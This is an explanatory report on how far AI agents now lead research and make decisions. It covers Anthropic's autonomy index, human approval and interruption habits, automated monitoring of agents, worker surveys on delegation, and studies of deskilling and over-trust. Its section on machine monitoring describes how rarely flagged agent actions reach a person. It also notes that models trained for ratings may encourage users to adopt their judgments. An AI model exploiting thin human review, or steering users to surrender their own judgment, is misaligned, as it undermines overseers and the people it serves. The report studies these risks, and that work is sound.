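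The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates" under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads" under supervision. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, so people still closely directed at least 64 per cent. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

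News reports overstated this. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described more than a quarter of the company's research and development as "driven by" Claude. In everyday English, someone who leads a project usually has a say in what it is for, but at level 4 a person has already decided that.

At the utility, an engineer might tell an agent to find out why the pumps near Harbour fail at night. If the agent proposes the causes, picks which to simulate and writes up the answer while she supervises, it leads the work at level 4. To reach level 5, it would have to notice the failures itself, decide they deserved attention, and change the pump controls after finding a remedy. Hypothesis generation and some research taste can pass to the agent at level 4. The main additions at level 5 are setting the goal at the start and authorising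 action at the end.

Work in which Claude set goals without a person would belong at level 5, so a rise from 1 to 26 per cent at level 4 is not evidence that Claude has begun to set goals. The absence of level 5 work is only weak evidence that Claude can't set them, since a company may require a person to start and approve the work.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. These records may miss decisions that people make in conversation or without telling anyone, which could make the human role look smaller than it is. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The trend is more reliable than the level if Anthropic used the same method in February and August. Even then, part of the rise could come from people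 giving Claude different tasks. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own success rates.

### Whether people use the control they have

A person who can stop an agent at any time might never check what it is doing. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before many kinds of action, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

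Anthropic thinks people learn to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. That may well be more effective, but someone who has stopped paying attention also approves everything automatically. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that as a group they are still paying attention, though the average could hide some who aren't. To distinguish attention from complacency, researchers would need to know how many errors each group let through, which records of approvals and interruptions don't include.

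Even attentive people don't have time to check everything agents do. With 5.7 agent-workdays for each researcher, agents run for about 46 hours during an eight-hour day, so a researcher who did nothing but check their work would have ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. This constraint shows that people are still checking, but it also gives the company a reason to check less or to have machines do it.

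Machines do most of the safety monitoring of agents at Anthropic. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor examined every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

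Business Today adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If so, it checks between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people see one in every one to two million through this channel. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, not poor research, and the employees who gave the agents their tasks presumably read much more. But software now gives most of the permissions for individual actions, which people once gave one at a time. People decide how strict the software should be and look at a very small number of its most worrying findings.

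### When overruling helps

Human control improves results only if people can tell when the machine is wrong. Suppose an agent decides which of 100 pipes to replace and gets 90 of them right. An engineer overrules it on eight pipes, correcting five mistakes and adding three, so the total rises to 92. A better agent then gets 98 right. If she still overrules eight, the total falls to 94 even if she corrects both of the agent's mistakes. For choices between two options, overruling helps only if the agent was wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrules, and its mistakes become harder to find as it improves.

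*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did best where people were better than the AI, and it lost ground where the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. Most of these studies predate today's agents, and many used AI that gave a single piece of advice, such as whether a review was fake, so their averages are a poor guide to how well people and agents do now. The cause of the losses is more likely to have persisted, because it lies partly in how people weigh advice.

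People can rely on algorithms too little or too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, studied 181 professional recruiters who assessed job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to take the recommended candidate automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Athey and colleagues' model predicts such a loss of effort when an employee expects the machine to do well.

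All these experiments had a correct answer to score decisions against. If the board overrules its agent because it cares more about Hillside than the agent assumed, the board has made no mistake, even if the agent's forecast was perfect. The evidence on over-trust therefore applies to the forecasts inside a decision, such as how many households would lose water. But a board used to accepting the forecasts may also accept the agent's weights, particularly if both arrive as a single recommendation.

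### Outside checks on the companies' figures

Anthropic and OpenAI produced the main data series on agents at work, and both sell the agents they describe. They may want to report high autonomy, because it makes a product look powerful, and also plenty of human control, because it makes the product look safe. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

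In May 2026, METR, an outside organisation, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how the company's staff used its models (METR 2026). METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they had actually taken 19 per cent longer. OpenAI researchers' statements about who had the key ideas may contain similar errors.

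Anthropic later gave METR much greater access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled how much of the work depends on people.

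An experiment inside ordinary work could settle more of this question than better records would. Before a researcher chose the next step, the software could privately record what the agent would have chosen. When the two differed, the team would pick at random which choice to follow. Unlike Anthropic's test of next steps, this experiment would show whether people's decisions improve the research, at least where everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement. The utility could use it to test decisions about which pump to inspect, but not the choice between Harbour and Hillside, because the engineers would first need the board to tell them which result was better.

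## Surveys of what people want to keep deciding

Surveys can measure which decisions people want to keep, but they are a poor guide to what agents can do. The water utility's board, for example, may want to choose between Harbour and Hillside itself even if an agent could choose well, and may gladly hand over the pump schedule to an agent that handles it badly. People's doubts about agents' ability do still affect their answers.

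### What workers would hand over

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations that mainly involve computers. Together, the workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs. They said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the task completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average answer was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, but for only 17.1 per cent of those in arts, design and media.

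Some of the tasks that workers most wanted to keep involve setting direction. Editors gave low scores to automating the planning of a publication's contents (1.67) and the assignment of topics to writers (1.80). But ticket agents were even less willing to give up tracing lost baggage (1.50), and computer scientists were very willing to hand over approving and adjusting their budgets (4.17), even though that means deciding on priorities.

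These lists of favourites are unreliable because people who do the same task often disagree. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in answers. With about eight ratings per task, chance differences in who answered would typically move a task's average by 0.4 points, which is more than the typical real difference between tasks of about 0.26 points. Results that pool hundreds of tasks are more reliable.

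The researchers also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks on the Human Agency Scale, from H1 (the agent works alone) to H5 (constant human involvement). Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 per cent and a lower one for the rest. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers' most common choice was H3, an equal partnership. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

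A worker who chooses a higher level than the experts doesn't necessarily want more control. A power company dispatcher who chose H4 where the experts chose H3 might be attached to her job, or might know how often the instruments give false readings. Planners also sometimes chose lower levels than the experts. Transportation planners mostly chose H3 for work that the experts thought needed H4.

Workers' spoken answers suggest that many of their objections to AI could fade as agents improve. When the researchers asked how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent expressed fear or dislike. Of these, 45 per cent doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable enough, and 23 per cent feared for their jobs. Only 16.3 per cent, or fewer than one in twenty of all workers, objected that AI lacked human qualities, a category that included wanting to keep control of creative work and decisions. The true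 share could be higher, since the researchers did not ask about it directly.

### Planning, priorities and judgment

Shao and colleagues also grouped the tasks into 27 kinds of activity and ranked them by how much human involvement the experts thought they needed. Organising, planning and prioritising work came first. Developing long-range objectives and strategies was fifth, judging the quality of things or people seventh, thinking creatively tenth, and making decisions and solving problems twelfth. Scheduling was second from last. At the utility, this would mean that deciding which repairs matter most needs far more human involvement than scheduling them.

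The ranking broadly fits the usual account of what stays with people, but it reflects experts' opinions of early 2025 systems rather than what workers want. The experts agreed only moderately with one another. They rated mathematics as one of only two occupations where most tasks needed a person throughout, and at the time one mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment". Such judgments can go out of date within a year or two.

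Long-range planning is probably under-represented as well, because the researchers kept only tasks that people do at least monthly. That rule would exclude a ten-year replacement plan or a yearly vote on water bills.

### Liking a task does not protect it

The difference between the tasks people want to keep and the tasks that are hard for machines matters in practice. In Shao and colleagues' data, workers' wish to automate a task was only weakly correlated with experts' view of whether AI could do it (0.17). Workers were less willing to give up tasks they enjoyed.

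Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers what 171 tasks meant to them. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI more strongly with creativity, happiness and freedom to act, and less exposed tasks with emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships. So the parts of a job that give people a sense of agency may be among the first that AI can take over. But the researchers estimated exposure from patents, which are better evidence of what inventors are working on than of what agents can already do. They also counted tasks as exposed if AI would only speed them up.

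### Four things to hand over separately

Someone can let an agent do all the work and still want to make the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) divides delegation into four parts. Suppose an agent manages a household's spending. Execution is how much of the work the agent does, such as sorting the bills and cancelling subscriptions. Collaboration is how far the householder stays involved, perhaps by answering the agent's questions. Leadership is how far the agent directs the work, for instance by proposing what to cut first. Authority is whether the agent must wait for the householder's approval before it cancels anything.

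Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI before took part in a survey. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life, out of a pool of 45 tasks, and said how much of it an AI system should do if it could do everything. People chose "the entire amount" in 15 per cent of cases and "none" in 16 per cent. For travel, 21.1 per cent would hand over the whole task and 10.4 per cent none of it. For mental health and emotional support, the figures were 10.0 and 31.8 per cent.

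When asked how far AI should lead in a team with a person, respondents gave an average answer of 2.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. They trusted human workers (3.41) and human-AI teams (3.43) about equally, and agents alone less (3.02). These answers are evidence that people want humans involved.

The amount of collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they would delegate, once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. People can therefore want an agent to do much of a task and still expect to stay involved.

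The evidence on final authority is thinner, because Wheeler and colleagues didn't ask people to rate its importance. They inferred it from written answers about how people would like the AI to do the task. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps control of important decisions. Only 8.8 per cent of the usable answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final choice for a person, but this probably understates how many people want that control, since others may have taken it for granted. People who refused all AI involvement in a task weren't shown the question.

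The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. More than half used language models at least daily, so the general public may be less willing to delegate. None of the 45 tasks involved setting an organisation's goals or making a multi-year plan. The survey shows how people want to share decisions about their own errands, health and money with AI, but not whether the residents of Hillside would accept an agent's decision about their pipes.

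### Doing something for its own sake

Wheeler and colleagues use "experiential value" to mean the value people get from taking part in an activity, beyond the value of its result. For example, someone who keeps a diary to work out what she feels has little use for a perfectly written entry that she didn't write herself. The researchers asked people how much they would worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could fully do a task. The more people worried, the less of the task they wanted to delegate.

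Worry was only weakly associated with delegation. With other factors held constant, the most worried respondents scored about 0.3 points lower than the least worried on the five-point delegation scale. Respondents who trusted the agent completely and those who didn't trust it at all differed by about 1.9 points. These are associations, and someone who dislikes the idea of an agent may report both low trust and high worry.

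Better agents may earn more trust, but they can't give people the experience of doing something themselves. That experience is a reason for people to keep making only some kinds of decisions. A person may enjoy planning her garden over several years, and an entrepreneur may care about pursuing her own vision. But few residents would pay higher water bills to let their utility's planner keep doing work she enjoys.

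People may welcome a lot of help even with activities whose whole point is taking part. Respondents refused AI altogether in 9.7 per cent of cases for learning, the lowest rate of any area. Someone studying a language, for example, can let an agent make the flashcards because she still does the learning.

### Lists of what only humans can do

Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management started from human abilities rather than from what people want, and sorted these abilities into five groups with the acronym EPOCH: empathy, presence, opinion (including judgment and ethics), creativity, and hope (including vision and leadership). Goal setting, value judgment and hypothesis generation seem to fall within the last three.

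MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings* describes how researchers rated nearly 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They first grouped similar tasks from different jobs into 750 clusters, so that reviewing a design counted as similar work in game design and engraving. They scored each cluster on the risk that AI would replace people, the potential for AI to help them, and how much the work relied on EPOCH abilities. They then compared the scores with changes in US employment from 2016 to 2024. All five groups of abilities were associated with employment growth, most strongly hope and then opinion.

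Employers did hire more people for this kind of work, but most of those years came before ChatGPT, so we can learn little from the growth about competition from agents. The growth could also reflect other changes, such as an ageing population's need for nurses. Employment fell where AI could replace workers, but it also fell where AI had high potential to help them, because firms could produce more without hiring.

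The EPOCH score is also partly circular. Loaiza and Rigobon chose its abilities because they believed AI lacked them, so a high score reflects that belief. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, objects that the method depends on a good analysis of AI's capabilities, which he thinks nobody has yet. If a new model learned to form good hypotheses, that task would keep its high score until someone revised the list of abilities.

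Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), in *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, say that they are asking which capabilities AI will "never be able to substitute". They base their answer on five technical limits of systems that learn patterns from data. A set of slides from the following year, Rigobon (2026), in *The EPOCH of AI*, puts a machine-learning response beside each one:

| Limit | Response from machine learning |
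|---|---|
| Little data | Built-in assumptions that help a system generalise |
| Cases far from the data | Methods that stay reliable within limits set from outside |
| Several acceptable outcomes | Training in values, imposed from outside |
| An outcome that is a relationship | Simulations with several learning agents, though most solutions need human input |
| Beliefs that differ from the statistics | Filtered data or a human in the loop, imposed from outside |

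The first two limits are matters of degree, and newer models can overcome more of them. By contrast, Rigobon calls three of the responses "externally imposed", meaning that people have to supply the limits or values before a system can apply them widely. For example, an agent could apply the board's weighting of Hillside against Harbour to every pipe, but the board would still have to choose that weighting.

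One of Loaiza and Rigobon's examples combines the two kinds of limit. A university compares an applicant from a wealthy family who has a grade average of 4.2 with one who has 4.1 after a much harder start in life. They argue that AI would fail here because it has had too few cases like the second to learn from. More data or a better model could improve the forecast of which applicant is more talented, but how much the university should do for people who have had fewer opportunities is a value judgment that more data wouldn't settle.

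The fact that AI isn't currently used for an activity doesn't show which kind of limit is responsible. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) found no recorded AI applications for activities such as conferring, collaborating and complying with rules. It suggests that these activities may require EPOCH abilities, but that people's preferences, worries about accountability and organisational customs may also keep AI out.

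Agreement between such ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that most relied heavily on the same database. If the database describes a job badly, many of the studies will share the mistake. It also can't include tasks that agents have yet to create.

### Wishes and what people actually delegate

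The best test of these wishes would be to ask people what they want to keep and then record what the same people hand over. Shao and colleagues came closest, comparing their survey with usage records from December 2024 and January 2025 for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of Claude.ai use. Some of these occupations may be small, and early chatbot users were not typical workers. The comparison shows that usage is a poor measure of what people want, but because the survey and the records cover different people, it cannot show whether people keep the decisions they say they will keep.

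Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it. Using AI may have made them more willing to delegate, or people who were already more willing may have tried it first. In Anthropic's records of its coding agent, experienced users let it act without asking for permission about twice as often as new users. This difference fits either explanation.

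Keeping a decision also takes more time as agents produce more. Suppose a board member says she wants to read every proposal before the utility acts on it. At two hours each, four proposals a month take her eight hours, but 60 proposals from an agent would take 120. She may have been sincere when she expected to spend eight hours a month, but she may not want to spend 120. Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay for AI to do each task, and the median was $10 for a single use. They did not ask how much money or time people would give up to keep doing it themselves.

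## Studies of what is lost when goals and plans are delegated

People who hand decisions to an agent may get worse at deciding, consider fewer options, or stop feeling that the work is theirs, even if the agent decides well. Researchers have measured the loss of skill most directly, but in tasks such as reading scans and writing code rather than in setting goals. The claim that whole societies could lose control of their institutions rests almost entirely on argument.

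### Doctors who worked without AI again

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark likely growths on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced this software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without the software in the three months after. According to The Hospitalist, every doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

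HMP Global Learning Network gives the margin of error for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest, in Scientific American, that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that the heavier workload could have caused the decline. The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers concluded that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but a centre that had an unusually good three months would probably have done worse in the next three anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the result as an early signal that needs testing,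 because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

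| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and had different complaints. After adjusting for these differences, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change from the first phase to the last. The software therefore neither weakened the doctors' skill nor lastingly improved it. However, three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the group's result is imprecise. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

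### Learning with an assistant

A beginner can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at Anthropic in which 52 programmers had to learn an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could consult a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

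Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the average quiz scores as 50 per cent for programmers who had the chatbot and 67 per cent for those who didn't. Shen and Tamkin also put the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 per cent. The two groups differed most on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The chatbot didn't save a significant amount of time, since some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to it. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, though, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

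How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the chatbot's users into six groups. The twelve people in the three low-scoring groups left the code or the debugging to the chatbot, and their average score works out at about 33 per cent. The twelve in the other groups asked about concepts or had the chatbot explain its code, and they averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than people without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and better programmers may ask better questions. The groups were also small, with two to seven people each.

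Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more damage than chatbots, because writing a question takes thought and people need to write fewer questions when they use an agent. Their trial didn't test this.

Other experiments find that people do better while they have AI and worse afterwards. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding assessment and students without it scored 0.69. Right after the session, though, 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 per cent of the others. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Participants chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

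### When practice with AI builds skill

AI can also speed up learning, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) collects several cases. Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. The students' practice grades rose by 48 per cent, but their grades in exams without AI fell by 17 per cent. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. Training against chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. When an AI assistant at a call centre broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it.

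A three-month experiment with patent lawyers had more mixed results. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI while others had let it do the work.

Better-designed AI systems may help people learn more. In a test by its developers, *AI Cosmos* (2026), a system built for teaching, produced larger immediate learning gains than a plain assistant. Its lead over a model set up to act as a teacher was too small to be statistically clear. Both comparisons were with other AI systems, so they don't show whether people would have learned more without AI.

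Yao's own study covers years of practice instead of minutes. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, and looked for signs that they were practising with AI, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, those who showed stronger signs after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. He found no significant shortfall among users who had qualified for contests that ban AI. He suggests that people who let AI replace their practice fail to qualify, while people who use it to practise more succeed. However, he couldn't observe anyone using AI, and a programmer who suddenly solves more problems at the first attempt may just have improved.

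None of these studies tested skill at setting goals, so applying them to goals is an inference. Doctors look for growths every working day, and programmers find out within minutes that their code has failed. A water utility's board, by contrast, rarely chooses a ten-year goal and learns slowly whether it chose well. It may have less skill to lose, but it would take longer to notice and recover from a loss. The board seems more likely to lose the knowledge behind its choices, such as why outages in Hillside last for days. The coding trial is relevant here because it tested whether people understood work they had just finished.

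Supporters of delegation can answer that it frees time for choosing. An engineer who no longer redoes the repair schedule after each burst could spend the afternoon in Hillside learning how an outage affects people there. This is plausible, but it depends on whether she saves time and how she uses it. The records companies keep on AI use are little help here. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records cover the use of existing skills far better than the growth of new ones, while experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

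### Where future judges come from

At Anthropic, new employees start with tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, they are given a problem, such as a network that slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what a team should build next. Claude can now do much of the first two kinds of work. If people learn to choose goals by doing that work first, the company may eventually run short of people who can choose them. Catalini and colleagues predict such a shortage with their "missing junior loop".

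Payroll records give some idea of whether firms are already hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

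Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment has kept growing. The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. This pattern is consistent with agents taking over work that beginners used to do.

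Remote work is a rival explanation. Many jobs that AI can do are also jobs people can do from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners if they are hard to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists after they account for remote work and for rising interest rates, but shrinks when they account for education. Something else may be reducing demand for graduates, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers add that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and they don't claim that AI caused it.

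Other studies disagree about whether AI has affected jobs at all. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in the US and UK. But critics disputed the first version of the payroll study as soon as it came out, according to Fortune (2026). *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found practically no effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in Denmark, though its data predate most of today's agents.

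Even if AI explains the whole gap, a count of jobs doesn't measure judgment. A utility that hires 81 graduates instead of 100 can probably still find one good chief planner among them. A greater risk may be that the 81 spend their first years accepting agents' work without learning to judge it, which payroll records wouldn't show. Catalini and colleagues also see a more hopeful possibility, that practice with AI could help people master a field faster and find out sooner what they are good at. A graduate directing several agents might make real choices about a project in her first year instead of her tenth, but to learn from those choices she would need to find out how they turned out.

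### Choosing what the machine expects

A prediction can influence a choice without containing any advice. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone.

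Taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B, because the contents were already fixed. Yet in the largest experiment, between 42 and 45 per cent of people took only Box B, compared with about 15 per cent when people were told that a random process had filled it. If the box was full, people who took only Box B got $3 instead of $4, which reduced the whole group's average earnings by 10.7 per cent. If it was empty, they got nothing instead of $1, and the group's average earnings fell by 42.9 per cent.

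The AI system made no real predictions, and the researchers said nothing about how accurate it was. In another experiment, people played five rounds against a system that always predicted they would take both boxes. In the last round, 31 per cent still took only Box B.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether taking one box is a mistake, and Naito and Shirado don't call it irrational. If you believe that the system knows you well, your choice is evidence of what is in the box. Human predictions have this effect too. In written scenarios, such as one about a job interview, participants followed the one-box pattern in 11 per cent of choices without a prediction, 27 per cent with an AI's prediction and 37 per cent with a human expert's. But an agent that has a person's records can make far more predictions about her than any expert would.

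The experiment concerned a dollar rather than goals. If the utility's agent told the board it expected a vote for lower bills, some members might start to treat that vote as settled, but nobody seems to have tested this. A forecast could also have the opposite effect on people who dislike being predictable.

### Many people asking the same model

AI advice can improve individual decisions while making a group's decisions worse. In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, summarised by Yao, people who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers converged. They lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, so groups of people working with AI were far less effective than groups without it.

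Suppose ten water utilities are each deciding whether to adopt a new pipe lining, and each has a 70 per cent chance of deciding correctly. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3 to the power of ten, or about six in a million. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time would improve every utility's odds. But if all ten follow the same agent, there is a 20 per cent chance that they all make the same mistake, and none could then learn from a utility that chose differently. Real utilities were never fully independent, since their engineers read the same journals and hire the same consultants, so the actual loss would be smaller.

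Creative work shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers get story ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. Science may be narrowing too. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41 million research papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while AI adoption was associated with a fall of nearly 5 per cent in the range of topics studied. Much of that research used older kinds of machine learning, which work best where data is already plentiful, so the narrowing may be due more to the supply of data than to scientists getting similar advice from AI.

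Convergence is fairly easy to prevent, at least in research. In the weak-supervision study, different starting points kept the Claude agents from converging. Ten utilities could also vary their agents' starting points, or use agents from different companies. But they would have to want the variety, and a single utility gains little from trying the less promising option.

The similarity matters more when it extends to values. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, argue that relatively few institutions build general-purpose models, while users differ in their cultures, commitments and ideas of a good life. If people rely on these models to decide what matters, the authority to define goals could concentrate in those institutions. The paper proposes a new kind of agent and doesn't measure whether this is happening.

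### Handing over the judgment itself

Some people let advice replace their own thinking, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". In their experiments, which Yao also summarises, people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported greater confidence even after the AI had made mistakes. Other researchers have found similar over-trust among recruiters.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used a language model to screen about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to find out how often this happens outside the laboratory. In about one conversation in 2,100, the model flagged a severe risk that the user would adopt Claude's value judgments in place of her own, for example by letting Claude decide whether her partner was a bad person. In about one in 6,000, it flagged a severe risk that the user would act against her own values, for example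 by sending a personal message exactly as Claude had written it. Milder cases were much more common.

These rates are low, but a service with millions of conversations a day would still have hundreds or thousands of severe cases daily. Users also rated the flagged conversations higher than others, so a company that trained its models to earn good ratings could make the problem worse without intending to. When there were signs that people had acted on Claude's judgment, their ratings were lower than usual, and some said they regretted it.

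Sharma and colleagues used another model to rate the potential for harm, and they couldn't follow people after the conversation ended. People can also ask what to do without giving up their judgment. They have long taken such questions to friends, priests and lawyers, and someone who argues with a thought partner may end up with a clearer view of her own. The study also looked at conversations, in which the user still has to act. A user whose agent acts for her could skip that step, so the rates for chat may be a poor guide to delegation.

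### Favours nobody asks for any more

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a few remarks by unnamed employees about working life. One describes work as having run on "a gift economy of small favors between humans". Helping a colleague with a script, the employee says, created a small debt and kept each of them aware of what the other was doing. In this account, Claude is faster and creates no debt, but colleagues no longer hear the questions that people ask Claude instead. OpenAI's report of fewer questions in one of its support channels fits this account.

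In another remark, an employee says that on days when everything works, they can't help thinking that "nothing I do matters". On days when everything breaks, they realise that they no longer know what they have been doing. The second complaint is more relevant to who sets the goals. Someone who feels useless can still choose well, but it is hard to decide what a project should do next without knowing its current state.

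Anthropic selected these anecdotes, and nobody knows how many of its employees would agree. Others in the same article sound delighted. One calls the past year of handing work over to Claude "a crazy adventure", and another is impressed that Claude finished a piece of work in a day or two with little help. The company also says its staff now get to projects they would otherwise never have started. A survey of 1,943 US workers by Kim and colleagues, which Yao cites, suggests that how people see AI affects their effort. Those who said AI complemented their work had worked harder since it arrived, unlike those who said it replaced their effort. But people who were already keen on their jobs may have been more inclined to describe AI as a complement.

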